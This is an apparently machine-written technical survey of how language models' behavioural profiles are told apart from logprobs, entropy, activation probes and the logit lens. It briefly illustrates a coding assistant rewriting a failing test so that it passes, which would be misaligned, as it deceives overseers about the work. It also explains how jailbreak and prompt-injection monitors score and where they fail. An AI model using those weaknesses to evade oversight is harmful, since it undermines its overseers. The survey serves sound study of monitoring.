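# Telling a Language Model's Behavioural Profiles Apart from Signals Read at Inference Time

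## What a language model exposes while it runs

A language model reads text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or part of a word) that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats until the answer is complete. Users see only the text, but at every step the model also computes the full set of probabilities and, in each layer of the network, the long lists of numbers that produce them. Researchers use statistics of these signals to work out which model is answering, whether someone has altered it, what role it is playing, and whether something unusual is happening, such as a jailbreak (a prompt that gets a model to do what its developers trained it to refuse). Their success depends heavily on which signals they can read.

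### From prompt to next token

Take the prompt "The capital of France is". Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, lay out what happens to it in a transformer, the design behind almost all current language models. A tokenizer cuts the prompt into tokens, here perhaps five. The model looks up a vector, a list of numbers, for each token and passes these vectors through a stack of layers. Each layer has an attention block, which gathers information from earlier tokens (this is how "capital" and "France" come to affect the vector at "is"), and a feed-forward block, which transforms each token's vector separately. Neither block overwrites the vector. Both add to it, and *A Geometric Perspective on Next-Token Prediction in Large Language Models* (2026) puts the whole update in one line:

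hₗ = hₗ₋₁ + attentionₗ + feed-forwardₗ

Here hₗ is the token's hidden state, or activation, after layer l. The model in *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (2026) has 32 layers and hidden states of 4,096 numbers, so its hidden states total 131,072 numbers per token.

The hidden state at the last token decides what comes next, since only that position has access to the entire prompt. The output layer normalises this final hidden state and multiplies it by a large matrix, which yields one score, a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns logits into probabilities:

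p(i) = exp(zᵢ / T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ / T)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and T is the temperature, a setting that users can often choose. Suppose the vocabulary held only "Paris", "Lyon" and "a", with logits of 5, 3 and 1. At temperature 1 their probabilities are 0.867, 0.117 and 0.016. At temperature 2 they flatten to 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. Such a set of probabilities is the next-token distribution, and the logarithm of the probability of any one token is its logprob, here −0.14 for "Paris" at temperature 1. The model draws a token at random from the distribution, appends it and runs again.

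Sampling a word discards most of the information in the distribution. Someone who sees the word "Paris" has one sample and cannot tell whether the word's probability was 0.867 or 0.4. Repeating the prompt a hundred times would narrow the probability to within about 0.07.

### Three access levels

An observer may see only a model's text, its text and logprobs, or its text, logprobs and activations. The model's distributional state consists of the statistics of its next-token distributions and hidden states on a given input. Each level of access exposes a different share of that state.

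An observer who sees only text can still estimate a model's output distribution by repeating the same prompt. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, sent 165 models trivial requests, such as naming a random number between 1 and 100, and used the frequencies of the one-word answers as a fingerprint. But the text may be incomplete. Reasoning models generate tokens in which they work on a problem before answering, and OpenAI bills customers for these tokens without showing them. Hidden reasoning can make a text-only method fail. *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026) describes a test that examines the first output token, and reports that it failed on two of 131 endpoints (network addresses at which providers serve models) because the provider hid the reasoning that came first.

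Logprobs give far more information per request. An observer who has them can approximate entropy, a measure of how spread out the distribution is, or compare the model's preference for YES with its preference for NO. However, many endpoints don't return them. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, found that 23% of the endpoints they could reach on OpenRouter, a gateway to many providers, returned logprobs, for between 5 and 20 tokens per step. The API reference for OpenAI's *Create chat completion* sets the maximum at 20 and warns that fewer may be returned. A generated token outside the top 20 gets the placeholder value −9999, which would badly distort any average that included it. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a user quotes an error message stating that reasoning models do not support logprobs,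 although GPT-5.1 did return some.

Truncated lists also limit comparison between models. *Diff Mining* (2026) describes a way to discover the aim of a model's fine-tuning (further training on a narrower set of examples) by comparing its token scores with those of the original model. The method uses only the ranking of the scores, so logprobs work as well as logits, but it works less well if a provider returns just five tokens and the two lists barely overlap. Chauvin and colleagues explain that logprobs also vary between identical requests, because a server processes several customers' requests together and may send a repeated request to different hardware.

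The operator of a model can read its activations, and so can anyone who runs an open-weight model on their own machines. With this access, an observer can compute everything above and also read each layer's hidden state. They can convert a middle layer's state into a next-token distribution with the model's own output layer, a technique called the "logit lens".

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) divides access differently, into black-box, grey-box and white-box. Its grey-box level includes both logprobs and limited access to activations. That grouping suits the paper's purpose of negotiating terms for outside evaluators, but it is too coarse for telling behavioural profiles apart, because someone who has logprobs but not activations can only infer the model's internal state from its outputs.

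The inference loses more on some tasks than on others. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) compared all three levels on the same task. They asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered YES every time. They measured each level by AUROC, the chance that a random positive case scores higher than a random negative one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The text scored 0.500. The gap between the logits for YES and NO, which anyone with both logprobs can compute, scored 0.887. A small classifier on the hidden states of layer 18 scored 0.964. The YES logit was higher on every trial, but the gap tended to be wider for valid conclusions, so moving the cut-off by one fitted number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

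In an 8-billion-parameter model of the same family, the gap between logits and hidden states nearly disappeared (0.980 against 0.989). When Villuri and colleagues had models write their own conclusions instead of judging given ones, ten features of the visible answer, such as length and formatting, matched or beat the hidden states. A high score from activations therefore shows little until it has been compared with scores from signals that are easier to obtain. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses* (2026) makes this comparison by first combining the prompts, outputs, repeated answers and available decoding signals into one predictor, then adding hidden states and counting only the gain in AUROC.

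### Probes, and three conditions that often get mixed up

The small classifier in that experiment is a probe. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) describe the simplest version in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*. They run labelled prompts through the model, store the hidden states from one middle layer, and learn a vector w of weights such that the average of w · xⱼ over all tokens j, with xⱼ the hidden state at token j, is high for harmful prompts and low for harmless ones. In use, a score above a chosen threshold raises an alarm. The model computes its hidden states anyway, so the probe adds very little computation, by their estimate less than a ten-thousandth of what a language model would need to check each prompt. Averaging can hide a short harmful passage in a long document, so one of their remedies uses the highest token score instead of the mean. Google has since deployed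 probes of this general type in Gemini.

Labels such as "black-box" and "training-free" tend to blur three separate conditions: the method needs no access to the model's weights or activations, it computes no gradients through the model, and it does not retrain the model. A gradient measures how much an output would change if one of the numbers used to compute it changed slightly, and computing it requires a backward pass through the network.

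Bruckner's one-word requests meet all of these conditions. A probe needs access to the model's internals, but it doesn't change the model or send gradients through it (training uses gradients only for the probe's own weights). Gradient-based attribution, which Ferrando and colleagues describe as a way of estimating how strongly each input token influenced a prediction, also leaves the model unchanged, but it needs both gradients and internals. Fine-tuning through a provider's API changes the model without showing the customer its weights.

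Some probes change the model whose signals they read. *Detection Is Not Early Warning* (2026), which examines alarms that follow a response token by token, includes "adapted" probes that also train small additional weight matrices in the model's layers.

### What there is to tell apart

A behavioural profile is any class that an observer wants to distinguish using these signals. The classes may be different models. For example, a firm might pay a reseller for a well-known model and get a cheaper one. Bruckner cites an audit in which 11 of 31 commercial endpoints serving Llama models gave outputs statistically incompatible with the developer's own weights. The classes may also be versions of the same model. A shop's support assistant might handle refunds differently on Monday because the provider updated the model over the weekend and kept the name. Chauvin and colleagues checked 189 endpoints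 for such changes every hour for more than four months. Their method can detect a single step of fine-tuning, but it does not distinguish new weights from a new system prompt or new hardware.

The other two kinds arise within one unchanged model. A role is the part the model plays, such as a patient maths tutor in one conversation and a pirate in another. A condition holds during a particular response. For example, a coding assistant with a failing test may either repair the program or rewrite the test so that it passes.

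A model or version usually stays in place long enough for an auditor to pool hundreds of answers. A role may last for one conversation and a condition for a few sentences, so the auditor often has to identify them from a single response and can't average out errors over many requests.

### How to score a separation

Every method here produces a score and compares it with a threshold. The true-positive rate is the share of real cases above the threshold, and the false-positive rate is the share of ordinary cases above it. Lowering the threshold raises both. AUROC summarises this trade-off over all possible thresholds, so it is convenient for comparing methods, but it does not show how any one threshold will perform.

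Identity checks often use the equal error rate, which is the error rate at the threshold where the rates of wrong rejection and wrong acceptance are equal. With a finite sample the two rates may never match exactly, and *Bona fide Cross Testing Reveals Weak Spot in Audio Deepfake Detection Systems* (2025) gives the usual solution of averaging them at the threshold where they are closest. Bruckner compared two halves of the same model's answers in genuine trials, and halves from different models in impostor trials. The equal error rate was 7.3% with all 40 prompts and 10.6% with eight prompts (roughly 120 requests).

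Tests for a change in a model usually produce a p-value, the probability of a difference at least as large as the observed one if nothing had changed. The auditor declares a change when the p-value falls below a significance level chosen in advance. Statistical power is the chance that the test will detect a real change, and it grows with the number of samples and the size of the change. If a test has little power, failing to detect a change is only weak evidence that the model stayed the same. The significance level is the test's false-positive rate, so false alarms accumulate when the test is repeated. An hourly test at the 5% level would raise about 438 false alarms a year on an endpoint that never changed.

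The same arithmetic applies to any rare target. The table gives invented scores for 10,000 responses, 100 of them from jailbreaks, with an AUROC of 0.95.

| Score | Jailbreaks (100) | Ordinary responses (9,900) | Alarms if the threshold is the bottom of this band | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 to 1 | 60 | 99 | 159 | 38% |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 25 | 396 | 580 | 15% |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 10 | 990 | 1,580 | 6% |
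| below 0.5 | 5 | 8,415 | 10,000 | 1% |

A threshold of 0.7 catches 85% of the jailbreaks with a false-positive rate of only 5%, and still 495 of the 580 alarms are false. If half of the responses were jailbreaks, the same detector at the same threshold would be right in 94% of its alarms, with no change in AUROC. In general, when a fraction π of cases are real,

share of alarms that are real = π·TPR / (π·TPR + (1 − π)·FPR)

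where TPR and FPR are the true- and false-positive rates. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) makes the practical point that at a fixed rate of false blocking, more harmless traffic means more harmless requests blocked.

A detector can have a high AUROC and still miss many targets when false positives must be rare. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies* (2026), a monitor that combined activations with outwardly observable signals reached an AUROC of 0.957 on one test set, but caught only 64% of the targets at a threshold meant to keep false positives to 5%. For this reason, *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026) reports the true-positive rate at 1% false positives alongside AUROC. It leaves that entry blank for test sets with fewer than 100 negative cases, because a single false alarm would put the false-positive rate above 1%.

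AUROC also ignores timing. Nearly all the alarms in *Detection Is Not Early Warning* scored above 0.95. On two models, the alarm that scored best was a rule that fires only when a response reaches its length limit, and by then a model stuck in a loop has used its whole budget.

A probe's test results also depend heavily on which harmless cases the test includes. *Prompt-Injection Probes Learn the Conversation, Not Just the Injection* (2026) studies instructions that an attacker plants in material a model reads through its tools. A probe trained on standard data flagged a median of 80% of "clean twins", harmless inputs matched to the attacks. Adding matched harmless examples to the training data reduced this to 17%. If all harmless traffic looked like the twins and one input in a hundred carried an attack, a 17% rate would still produce about 17 false alarms for each attack.

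Whether such a rate is tolerable depends on what happens after an alarm. It would be far too high if every alarm blocked the user. Passing doubtful cases to a slower but better judge may take little enough compute to be practical. Kramár and colleagues used a language model for fewer than 10% of prompts, when the probe's score was neither clearly high nor clearly low, and the combination missed fewer attacks than the language model did alone.

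## Measuring the next-token distribution

A next-token distribution can hold more than 100,000 probabilities, so most methods first reduce it to a single number, usually surprisal, entropy or top-token probability. The same formulas work on the distributions that the logit lens derives from a middle layer.

### Surprisal, entropy and top-token probability

Surprisal is the negative logprob, −log p, of the token that appears in the text. A token with probability 1 has a surprisal of zero, and less probable tokens have higher values. In the example of France's capital, "Paris" has a surprisal of 0.14 nats and "Lyon" 2.14.

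Entropy describes the whole distribution. It is the average surprisal of all the tokens that could come next, weighted by their probabilities:

H = −Σᵢ p(i) log p(i)

For "Paris", "Lyon" and "a" this gives 0.44 nats. Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability. Its maximum is the logarithm of the vocabulary size, reached when all tokens are equally likely. The exponential of the entropy is easier to picture because it gives an equivalent number of equally likely options, about 1.6 for 0.44 nats.

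Top-token probability is the largest value in the distribution, so it does not measure how the remaining probability is divided. The distributions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3) both have a top-token probability of 0.7, but their entropies are 0.940 and 0.611 nats, because the first spreads the remaining 0.3 over three tokens instead of one.

A higher temperature raises entropy and lowers top-token probability, unless all tokens are already equally likely. At temperature 2, the entropy of the Paris example rises from 0.44 to 0.83. A token's surprisal can rise or fall. It rises from 0.14 to 0.41 for "Paris" and falls from 2.14 to 1.41 for "Lyon". An observer who has the full distribution and knows the temperature T can reverse these changes by multiplying every logprob by T and rescaling the probabilities to sum to 1. But this cannot reverse temperature's effect on which tokens the model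 draws, and every later distribution depends on those draws.

### From one token to a whole response

A 300-token response has 300 surprisals and 300 entropies. The surprisals add up to the negative log probability of the whole response, and this sum grows with almost every token. Long answers therefore look uncertain even if each token was easy to predict. *Revisiting Uncertainty Quantification Evaluation in Language Models* (2025) shows that this can skew comparisons between uncertainty measures, and *U-Space* (2026) adds that the probability of an answer depends on its wording. A correct answer with unusual phrasing gets a low probability.

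Summed entropies also grow with length, which is appropriate for some purposes. *Fine-Tuned Language Models Exhibit Improved Information Conveyance* (2026) explains that the sum, averaged over many sampled answers, estimates the entropy of the model's distribution over all possible answers to the prompt. Cutting answers off at a maximum length makes the estimate too low, by at most log |V| times the average number of tokens cut, where |V| is the vocabulary size.

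Most studies use the mean instead. Perplexity is the exponential of mean surprisal. At temperature 1, mean surprisal and mean entropy agree on average for on-policy text, which is text the model wrote. They can differ widely on another author's text, where surprisal measures how unlikely that author's words are under the model.

Dividing an uncertainty score by response length does not remove the influence of length. Vashurin, Goloburda and colleagues (2025), in *UNCERTAINTY-LINE*, had Llama 3.1 8B translate and summarise text and solve arithmetic problems, then fitted a straight line to uncertainty against length on 2,000 examples per dataset. Uncertainty based on the probability of the whole response rose with length, while perplexity and mean entropy fell, although both are averages. Translation quality hardly changed with length, so the fall was not simply due to longer translations being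 better. A likely cause is that longer responses contain a larger share of low-entropy tokens, since entropy usually declines as a response goes on (*LLM Probability Concentration*, 2025). Vashurin and colleagues correct for the trend by subtracting the fitted line from each score. Where quality also varies with length, they add back the part of the trend that reflects quality.

The maximum has a different problem, since a longer response has more chances to reach an extreme value. If one token in a hundred had an entropy above 2 nats, independently of the others, a 26-token answer would contain such a token 23% of the time and a 431-token answer 99% of the time. Quantiles don't grow with length in this way, but they are noisy in short answers, because the 90th percentile of 26 values depends on two or three tokens.

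### What truncated logprobs leave out

Suppose a provider returns only the top two logprobs for each of the distributions (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) and (0.7, 0.3). Summing the entropy terms for those two tokens gives the correct 0.611 nats for the second distribution, but 0.480 nats instead of 0.940 for the first. The first therefore appears to have lower entropy than the second, although its true entropy is higher.

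Published methods treat the missing probability differently. *Entropy Sentinel* (2026), which estimates a model's accuracy from its entropies, leaves it out. *HALT* (Shapiro, Taneja and Goel, 2026) rescales the returned probabilities to sum to 1, and *Entropy Heat-Mapping* (2025) counts all the missing probability as one extra token. The table applies each treatment to the example.

| Treatment | (0.7, 0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | (0.7, 0.3) |
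|---|---|---|
| All tokens available | 0.940 | 0.611 |
| Top two, rest left out | 0.480 | 0.611 |
| Top two, rescaled | 0.377 | 0.611 |
| Top two, rest as one token | 0.802 | 0.611 |

All three treatments underestimate entropy. Adding the extra token preserves the order of the two entropies here, but it would not for every pair of distributions. Entropies also cannot be compared directly between papers that use different treatments.

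Meng, Zhao and Run (2026), in *AdaKP*, derive exactly what is missing. If ε is the probability outside the returned list and Ĥ is the rescaled entropy, then

H = H₂(ε) + (1 − ε)·Ĥ + ε·H(tail)

where H₂(ε) is the entropy of a two-way choice with probabilities ε and 1 − ε, and H(tail) is the entropy of the missing tokens among themselves. An observer can compute everything except the last term, which is at most ε log |V|. With 5% of the probability missing and a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, that is 0.6 nats. Meng and colleagues wanted to rank hints for mathematics problems by how much each lowered entropy, and the typical differences between hints were smaller than that. The bound could not guarantee the right ranking, so they checked it by experiment. *Learned Hallucination Detection in Black-Box LLMs using Token-level Entropy Production Rate* (2025) points out that the uncertainty shrinks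 if the model samples only from, say, its top 50 tokens. With 20 of them returned, only 30 can share the missing probability, and the same term is at most 0.17 nats.

The top 20 logprobs usually cover most of the distribution. Shapiro and colleagues found that the top 20 tokens held between 95% and 99.7% of the probability in 12 models, and the top five between 88% and 98%. In *Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (2026), entropy from the top 20 correlated with exact entropy at 0.999. *Certain but not Probable?* (2025) likewise predicts only a slight underestimate from the 20 logprobs that OpenAI and DeepSeek returned at the time. But a correlation over all tokens largely reflects the difference between near-certain tokens and open choices. It could stay high even if truncation often reversed the order of two open choices by entropy, since open choices tend to have the most probability missing.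 That risk is considerably larger with only five logprobs.

### Entropy as a profile of a model

*Measuring and Analyzing Intelligence via Contextual Uncertainty in Large Language Models* (Shim, 2025) proposes characterising a model by its entropy decay curve, which tracks how the model's uncertainty about the next token falls as it reads more context. Shim takes 1,000 overlapping passages of k tokens from a book and computes two entropies. The first, hₖ, is the average entropy of the model's 1,000 next-token distributions. The second, Hₖ, is the entropy of the average of these distributions, which shows how varied the predictions are across the book. The curve plots uₖ = hₖ/Hₖ for k from 3 to 600. A value near 1 means that the context hardly narrows the prediction, and a value near 0 means that the model is almost certain of the next token.

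The table gives the ratio at 3 and at 600 tokens.

| Model | *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* | *Ulysses* | Kant's *Critique of Judgement* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3, 70.6 billion parameters | 0.867 → 0.015 | 0.827 → 0.026 | 0.862 → 0.195 |
| DeepSeek-R1, 8.2 billion | 0.566 → 0.169 | 0.560 → 0.381 | 0.575 → 0.354 |
| Qwen 2.5, 7.6 billion | 0.616 → 0.068 | 0.590 → 0.399 | 0.619 → 0.391 |

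Llama's curve is clearly different from the others, and it is stable within a book. Its ratio at 600 tokens stayed between 0.015 and 0.017 across three separate stretches of *Alice*, but it varies by a factor of 13 between books. Of the two smaller models, DeepSeek is more uncertain than Qwen at 600 tokens on *Alice* but less uncertain on the other two books. An auditor would therefore have to compare curves on the same text.

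Shim attributes Llama's steep decline to its size, but the three models also differ in family, training and tokenizer. Llama's entropy also starts oddly high. After three tokens of *Ulysses*, it averages 11.2 bits, equivalent to more than 2,000 equally likely tokens, while the smaller models average about 6 bits. Llama's training texts begin with a special marker, but the published procedure does not mention adding one to each passage. If the marker was missing, that might explain part of the difference.

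Shim interprets the near-zero end of the curve on *Alice* as a sign that Llama memorised the book, and contrasts it with genuine prediction on Kant. But Llama's ratio is almost as low on *Ulysses*, a notoriously unpredictable novel that is also in the public domain. Memorisation probably explains that result too. If so, the low end of the curve mostly reflects which books were in the training data.

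*Entropy and Attention Dynamics in Small Language Models* (Adeseye, Adeseye and colleagues, 2026) compared four models of 1 to 1.7 billion parameters on TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite plausible but false answers. The models answered with greedy decoding, which always takes the most likely token. Each sum in the table is the mean entropy multiplied by the answer length.

| Model | Answer length (tokens) | Mean entropy | Sum | 90th percentile | First fifth → last fifth |
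|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-1.5B | 26 | 0.124 | 3 | 0.018 | 0.528 → 0.002 |
| Qwen-1.7B | 431 | 0.374 | 161 | 1.079 | 0.245 → 0.500 |
| Llama-1B | 360 | 0.570 | 205 | 1.571 | 0.865 → 0.477 |
| Gemma-1B | 133 | 0.678 | 90 | 1.472 | 0.508 → 0.996 |

Adeseye and colleagues use these figures to classify DeepSeek and Llama as "deterministic", Gemma as "exploratory", and Qwen as "balanced", with moderate and stable entropy. The labels fit the numbers poorly, since Qwen's entropy doubles during an answer and Llama, labelled deterministic, has the second-highest mean. The ranking also depends on the summary statistic. Gemma has the highest mean, but Llama has the highest sum and 90th percentile.

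The entropies also appear to come from a single prompt, which would make the evidence much thinner than the benchmark's 790 questions suggest. The paper reports the peak size of each model's cache, a store of intermediate results that grows by a fixed amount per token. Given the models' known designs and four bytes per number, each peak is exactly the size needed for one prompt and answer of the reported lengths (454 tokens in total for Qwen). If those lengths were averages over hundreds of answers, the longer answers would have produced a larger peak. DeepSeek's drop from 0.528 to 0.002 would then be based on about five tokens at each end of one short answer.

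Even with many prompts, a gap in entropy would not establish a disposition such as caution or a tendency to explore. For example, halving all of a model's logits raises its entropy at every step but keeps the tokens in the same order, so with greedy decoding the model writes exactly the same answers. The halving changes the model's calibration, which is how well its probabilities match how often it is right. A tokenizer that cuts words into more pieces also lowers the mean entropy, because it creates more easy continuations.

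To isolate a disposition, researchers would need many prompts, the same text for every model, and a correction for calibration and tokenizer. An auditor who only wants to recognise a model can use any stable difference, whatever its cause. Training produces large differences. *LLM Probability Concentration* reports that alignment tuning, which trains a model to be helpful and safe, cuts the number of effective options per token by a factor of two to five overall, and in one case from 12 to 1.2 at the start of a response. An auditor may therefore be able to tell from low entropy that a model has had such training, but not which model it is.

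### Learning from the full sequence of distributions

Hand-made summaries discard most of the sequence. Surprisal, for example, is the same for any token with a probability of 0.1, whether that token is the most likely of many weak candidates or a poor alternative to a near-certain one. In *Beyond Next Token Probabilities*, Bar-Shalom, Frasca and colleagues (2026) train a small network, LOS-Net, on the distributions themselves.

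LOS-Net's input is a table with one row per token of text. Each row holds the 1,000 largest next-token probabilities in descending order. A second input gives the probability of the token that actually appears and its rank, meaning how many tokens were more likely. *Learning on LLM Output Signatures for Gray-Box Behavior Analysis* (2025), an earlier version of the paper, combines them as

p · r · w₁ + p · w₂

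where p is the probability, r is the rank rescaled to lie between −1 and 1, and w₁ and w₂ are learned vectors. LOS-Net compresses each row, attaches this encoding and passes the sequence through a small transformer, which produces one score for the whole text. It has about a million parameters and takes about a hundred-thousandth of a second per text. The language model stays unchanged, but LOS-Net needs labelled examples. Sorting lets it handle models with different vocabularies, at the cost of hiding which words the probabilities belong to. It cannot tell whether two leading candidates are synonyms or contradict each other.

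One of its tasks was to detect hallucinations, here meaning incorrect answers. The table gives AUROC for Mistral 7B on HotpotQA (questions that require several facts), IMDB (judging whether film reviews are positive) and Movies (questions about film roles).

| Method | HotpotQA | IMDB | Movies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean token probability | 0.63 | 0.54 | 0.61 |
| Transformer given only p and rank | 0.70 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
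| LOS-Net | 0.73 | 0.95 | 0.72 |
| Probe on activations | 0.73 | 0.92 | 0.72 |

Most of the large gain on IMDB comes from training a classifier at all. The full distributions add 0.03 to 0.05 over the transformer that receives only p and rank. On Llama 3 8B, LOS-Net scored higher than the activation probe on IMDB (0.91 against 0.81) but lower on HotpotQA (0.73 against 0.77). Reducing the input from 1,000 probabilities per token to ten lowered performance very little, with AUROC on HotpotQA for Mistral falling from 0.729 to 0.718.

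The other task was to detect whether a model had seen a given text in training (training-data contamination). On excerpts from books, LOS-Net scored between 0.89 and 0.96 on four models. The full distributions helped more on this task, adding 0.08 to 0.16 over the transformer without them. Bar-Shalom and colleagues kept all excerpts from a book on the same side of the split between training and test data, so LOS-Net could not succeed by recognising individual books. However, all the unseen books came out after 2023, so LOS-Net may partly have learned how older and newer prose differ. A test on old books that the models had never seen would show whether it did.

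This problem also affects the evidence on transfer. When Bar-Shalom and colleagues applied a contamination detector to a language model it had not been trained on, it beat all methods that work without a reference model in 10 of 12 pairings, but a difference between old and new prose would also carry over between models. For hallucinations, LOS-Net did not beat simple probability scores when transferred without further training. After ten more training passes over data from the new model or task, which took under a minute, it beat the best of those scores in 15 of 18 cases each for new models and new tasks.

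Shapiro and colleagues reached a similar result with the top 20 logprobs and a recurrent network, which processes tokens in sequence. They measured F1, which combines the share of alarms that are real with the share of errors caught, averaged over correct and incorrect responses. Their network scored 0.670, their version of LOS-Net 0.613, and the best classifier using only summary statistics 0.430. Length alone predicted errors with an AUROC of 0.56, against 0.72 for the network, so length explains little of the network's success. But the network's F1 fell to 0.540, close to the 0.507 of weighted random guessing, when they trained it on Llama 3.1 8B and applied it to logprobs from Qwen 2.5 7B.

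### When the provider returns no logprobs

Without logprobs, an observer has to rely on how often each answer appears when the same prompt is repeated. These frequencies reflect the temperature and any other sampling rules, so they describe the distribution the model samples from, which may differ from its raw distribution.

The probability of one common token is the easiest to estimate. *Predicting the Performance of Black-box LLMs through Follow-up Queries* (2025) needs only the probability of "yes" after each question in a series, and a classifier using sampled frequencies did about as well as one using the real probabilities. Rough estimates can also be enough if there are many. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) estimates the probability of the actual next token in many text excerpts. The correlation between the estimates and the true values was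 0.71 with one sample per excerpt, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with 16.

Rare tokens are much harder to measure. It takes about 3,000 requests to have a 95% chance of seeing a token with a probability of 0.001 at least once. Until the token appears, its estimated probability is zero and its estimated surprisal is infinite.

Unseen tokens also make entropy estimates too low on average, and *SENECA* (2026) reviews ways to correct for this. The Good–Turing method estimates the total probability of all unseen tokens as the number of tokens seen exactly once, divided by the number of samples. If 20 requests return "Paris" 14 times, "Lyon" three times and three other tokens once each, the estimate for unseen tokens is 3/20, or 0.15. The entropy of the observed frequencies is 0.98 nats, while the Chao–Shen estimate is 1.28 nats. The Chao–Shen estimator shrinks the observed frequencies to leave 0.15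 for unseen tokens, and gives extra weight to rare tokens because similarly rare ones have probably gone unseen.

These estimates cover one position in the text. To get a distribution for every token of a response, *A Training-free Method for LLM Text Attribution* (2025) gives the model the text up to each position and samples the next token repeatedly. A 300-token response with 100 samples per position requires 30,000 samples. The method works only if the provider lets users supply the beginning of an answer for the model to continue.

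## Measuring hidden states without gradients

Entropy and surprisal summarise the model's final next-token distribution. Someone who can read activations also has the hidden states of every layer, but the numbers in them have no labels. One way to interpret a hidden state is to convert it into a next-token distribution, then measure that distribution's entropy or its distance from the previous layer's distribution. Another is to collect the hidden states of many tokens and measure how they are spread out. Neither approach needs a backward pass through the model.

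### The logit lens

The logit lens comes from a blog post, nostalgebraist's *interpreting GPT* (2020). It treats the hidden state after a middle layer as if it were the final one, and passes it through the model's own final normalisation and output matrix W:

pₗ = softmax(W · norm(hₗ))

This amounts to skipping all the later layers. In the largest GPT-2, which has 48 layers, the guesses are often sensible well before the last layer. For the text "We train GPT-3, an aut", an early guess for the next token is "oreceptor", which changes to the correct "oregressive" in later layers.

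The lens is not guaranteed to work. Nostalgebraist points out that a model could rotate its hidden states at every layer and still compute the same output, and the lens would then return nonsense. Nostalgebraist suggests that GPT-2 doesn't do this because each layer adds to the hidden state instead of replacing it, and because training penalises large weights, which favours many small changes over a few big ones. Even in GPT-2, the lens shows only part of the information in the hidden states. In one example, the model has to repeat the word "plasma" from earlier in the text. The word becomes the top guess only in the last few layers, although the model must have kept enough information about it to copy it.

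The lens works much worse on some other models. *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens* (Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues, 2023) found that in BLOOM and OPT 125M, the lens's top prediction was the input token itself in more than half of the layers. The paper also measured the lens's bias in GPT-Neo-2.7B by comparing the lens's average distribution over a large body of text with the model's average output. At most layers the two differed by 4 to 5 bits of KL divergence, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. For comparison, the average outputs of two separate models, Pythia 160M and Pythia 12B, differed by 0.0068 bits.

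The tuned lens, introduced by Belrose and colleagues, learns a matrix A and a vector b for each layer and applies the logit lens to Ahₗ + b instead of the hidden state hₗ. Training brings each layer's prediction as close as possible to the model's final prediction. The model stays unchanged, but the training uses gradients, and with hidden states of 4,096 numbers each layer needs almost 17 million new weights. However, one lens can work for several versions of a model. Belrose and colleagues trained a lens on LLaMA 13B and applied it to Vicuna 13B, a fine-tuned version. On conversations it did about as well as a lens trained on Vicuna, and on general text it was at most 0.3 bits per byte worse.

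The choice of lens does not always matter. *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which studies whether open models can explain the behaviour of closed ones, repeated a layer-by-layer analysis with a tuned lens and found little change, though the check covered only one training run and 100 prompts. Bias is also less of a problem for recognising a model than for understanding it, because a consistently distorted reading can still identify the model but isn't a reliable measure of its confidence at that layer.

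### One entropy per layer

*Entropy-Lens* (Ali, Irwin and colleagues, 2025) reduces each of these distributions to its entropy. It applies the logit lens after every layer as the model generates a token, and the resulting list of entropies, one per layer, is the token's entropy profile. It then stacks the profiles of all the generated tokens into a table, so 32 tokens from a 32-layer model give 1,024 numbers. A nearest-neighbour classifier compares a new table with labelled ones and assigns it the most common class among the closest matches.

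The abstract of a later version of *Entropy-Lens* interprets a rise in entropy from one layer to the next as "expansion", meaning that more tokens become candidates, and a fall as "pruning". Skipping the layers with the most expansion usually reduced a model's multiple-choice accuracy more than skipping those with the most pruning.

The comparison covers nine models from the GPT, Gemma and Llama families, with 100 million to 9 billion parameters. In the GPT models, entropy starts high and falls gradually. In the Gemma models, it starts low, rises in the middle layers and falls again near the end. Entropy in the Llama models follows a similar course but rises more steeply and stays high for longer. Within each family, models of different sizes have similar entropy curves when depth is measured as a fraction of the total number of layers.

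These results come from a single prompt, "The concept of entropy, a brief essay:", and 64 generated tokens per model. Ali and colleagues compared the nine average profiles by eye. The profiles may also differ for simpler reasons than how each model family computes. Maximum entropy rises with vocabulary size, from 10.8 nats for GPT-2's 50,257 tokens to 12.4 nats for 250,000 tokens, and Ali and colleagues did not correct the profiles for this. Low entropy in the first layers could mean that the lens is returning the input token, as it does in BLOOM.

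A later version of the paper adds a classifier, which reached an F1 of 0.98 for a model's family and 0.96 for its size class. The profiles were split at random into training and test halves, so profiles from the same model could appear in both. The classifier could therefore score well on family and size by learning to recognise individual models. Showing that a family has its own profile would require excluding all of one model's profiles from training, then testing whether the classifier still identifies that model's family.

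The evidence on tasks is broader. Ali and colleagues took short children's stories and asked models to continue them, count their words, or name their subject or main idea. They used 800 prompts per task, with two wordings for each request, and varied whether the request came before or after the story. In some prompts they also shuffled the story's words. Across the six models, AUROC ranged from 0.948 for Llama 3.2 3B to 0.984 for the larger of two Gemma 2 models.

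They also repeated the test on the smaller Gemma 2 model, using only some of its layers. They sampled answers in this run instead of decoding deterministically, and the scores were lower overall.

| Layers used | AUROC for task type |
|---|---|
| First only | 0.683 |
| Middle only | 0.788 |
| Last only | 0.768 |
| First, middle and last | 0.861 |
| All | 0.905 |

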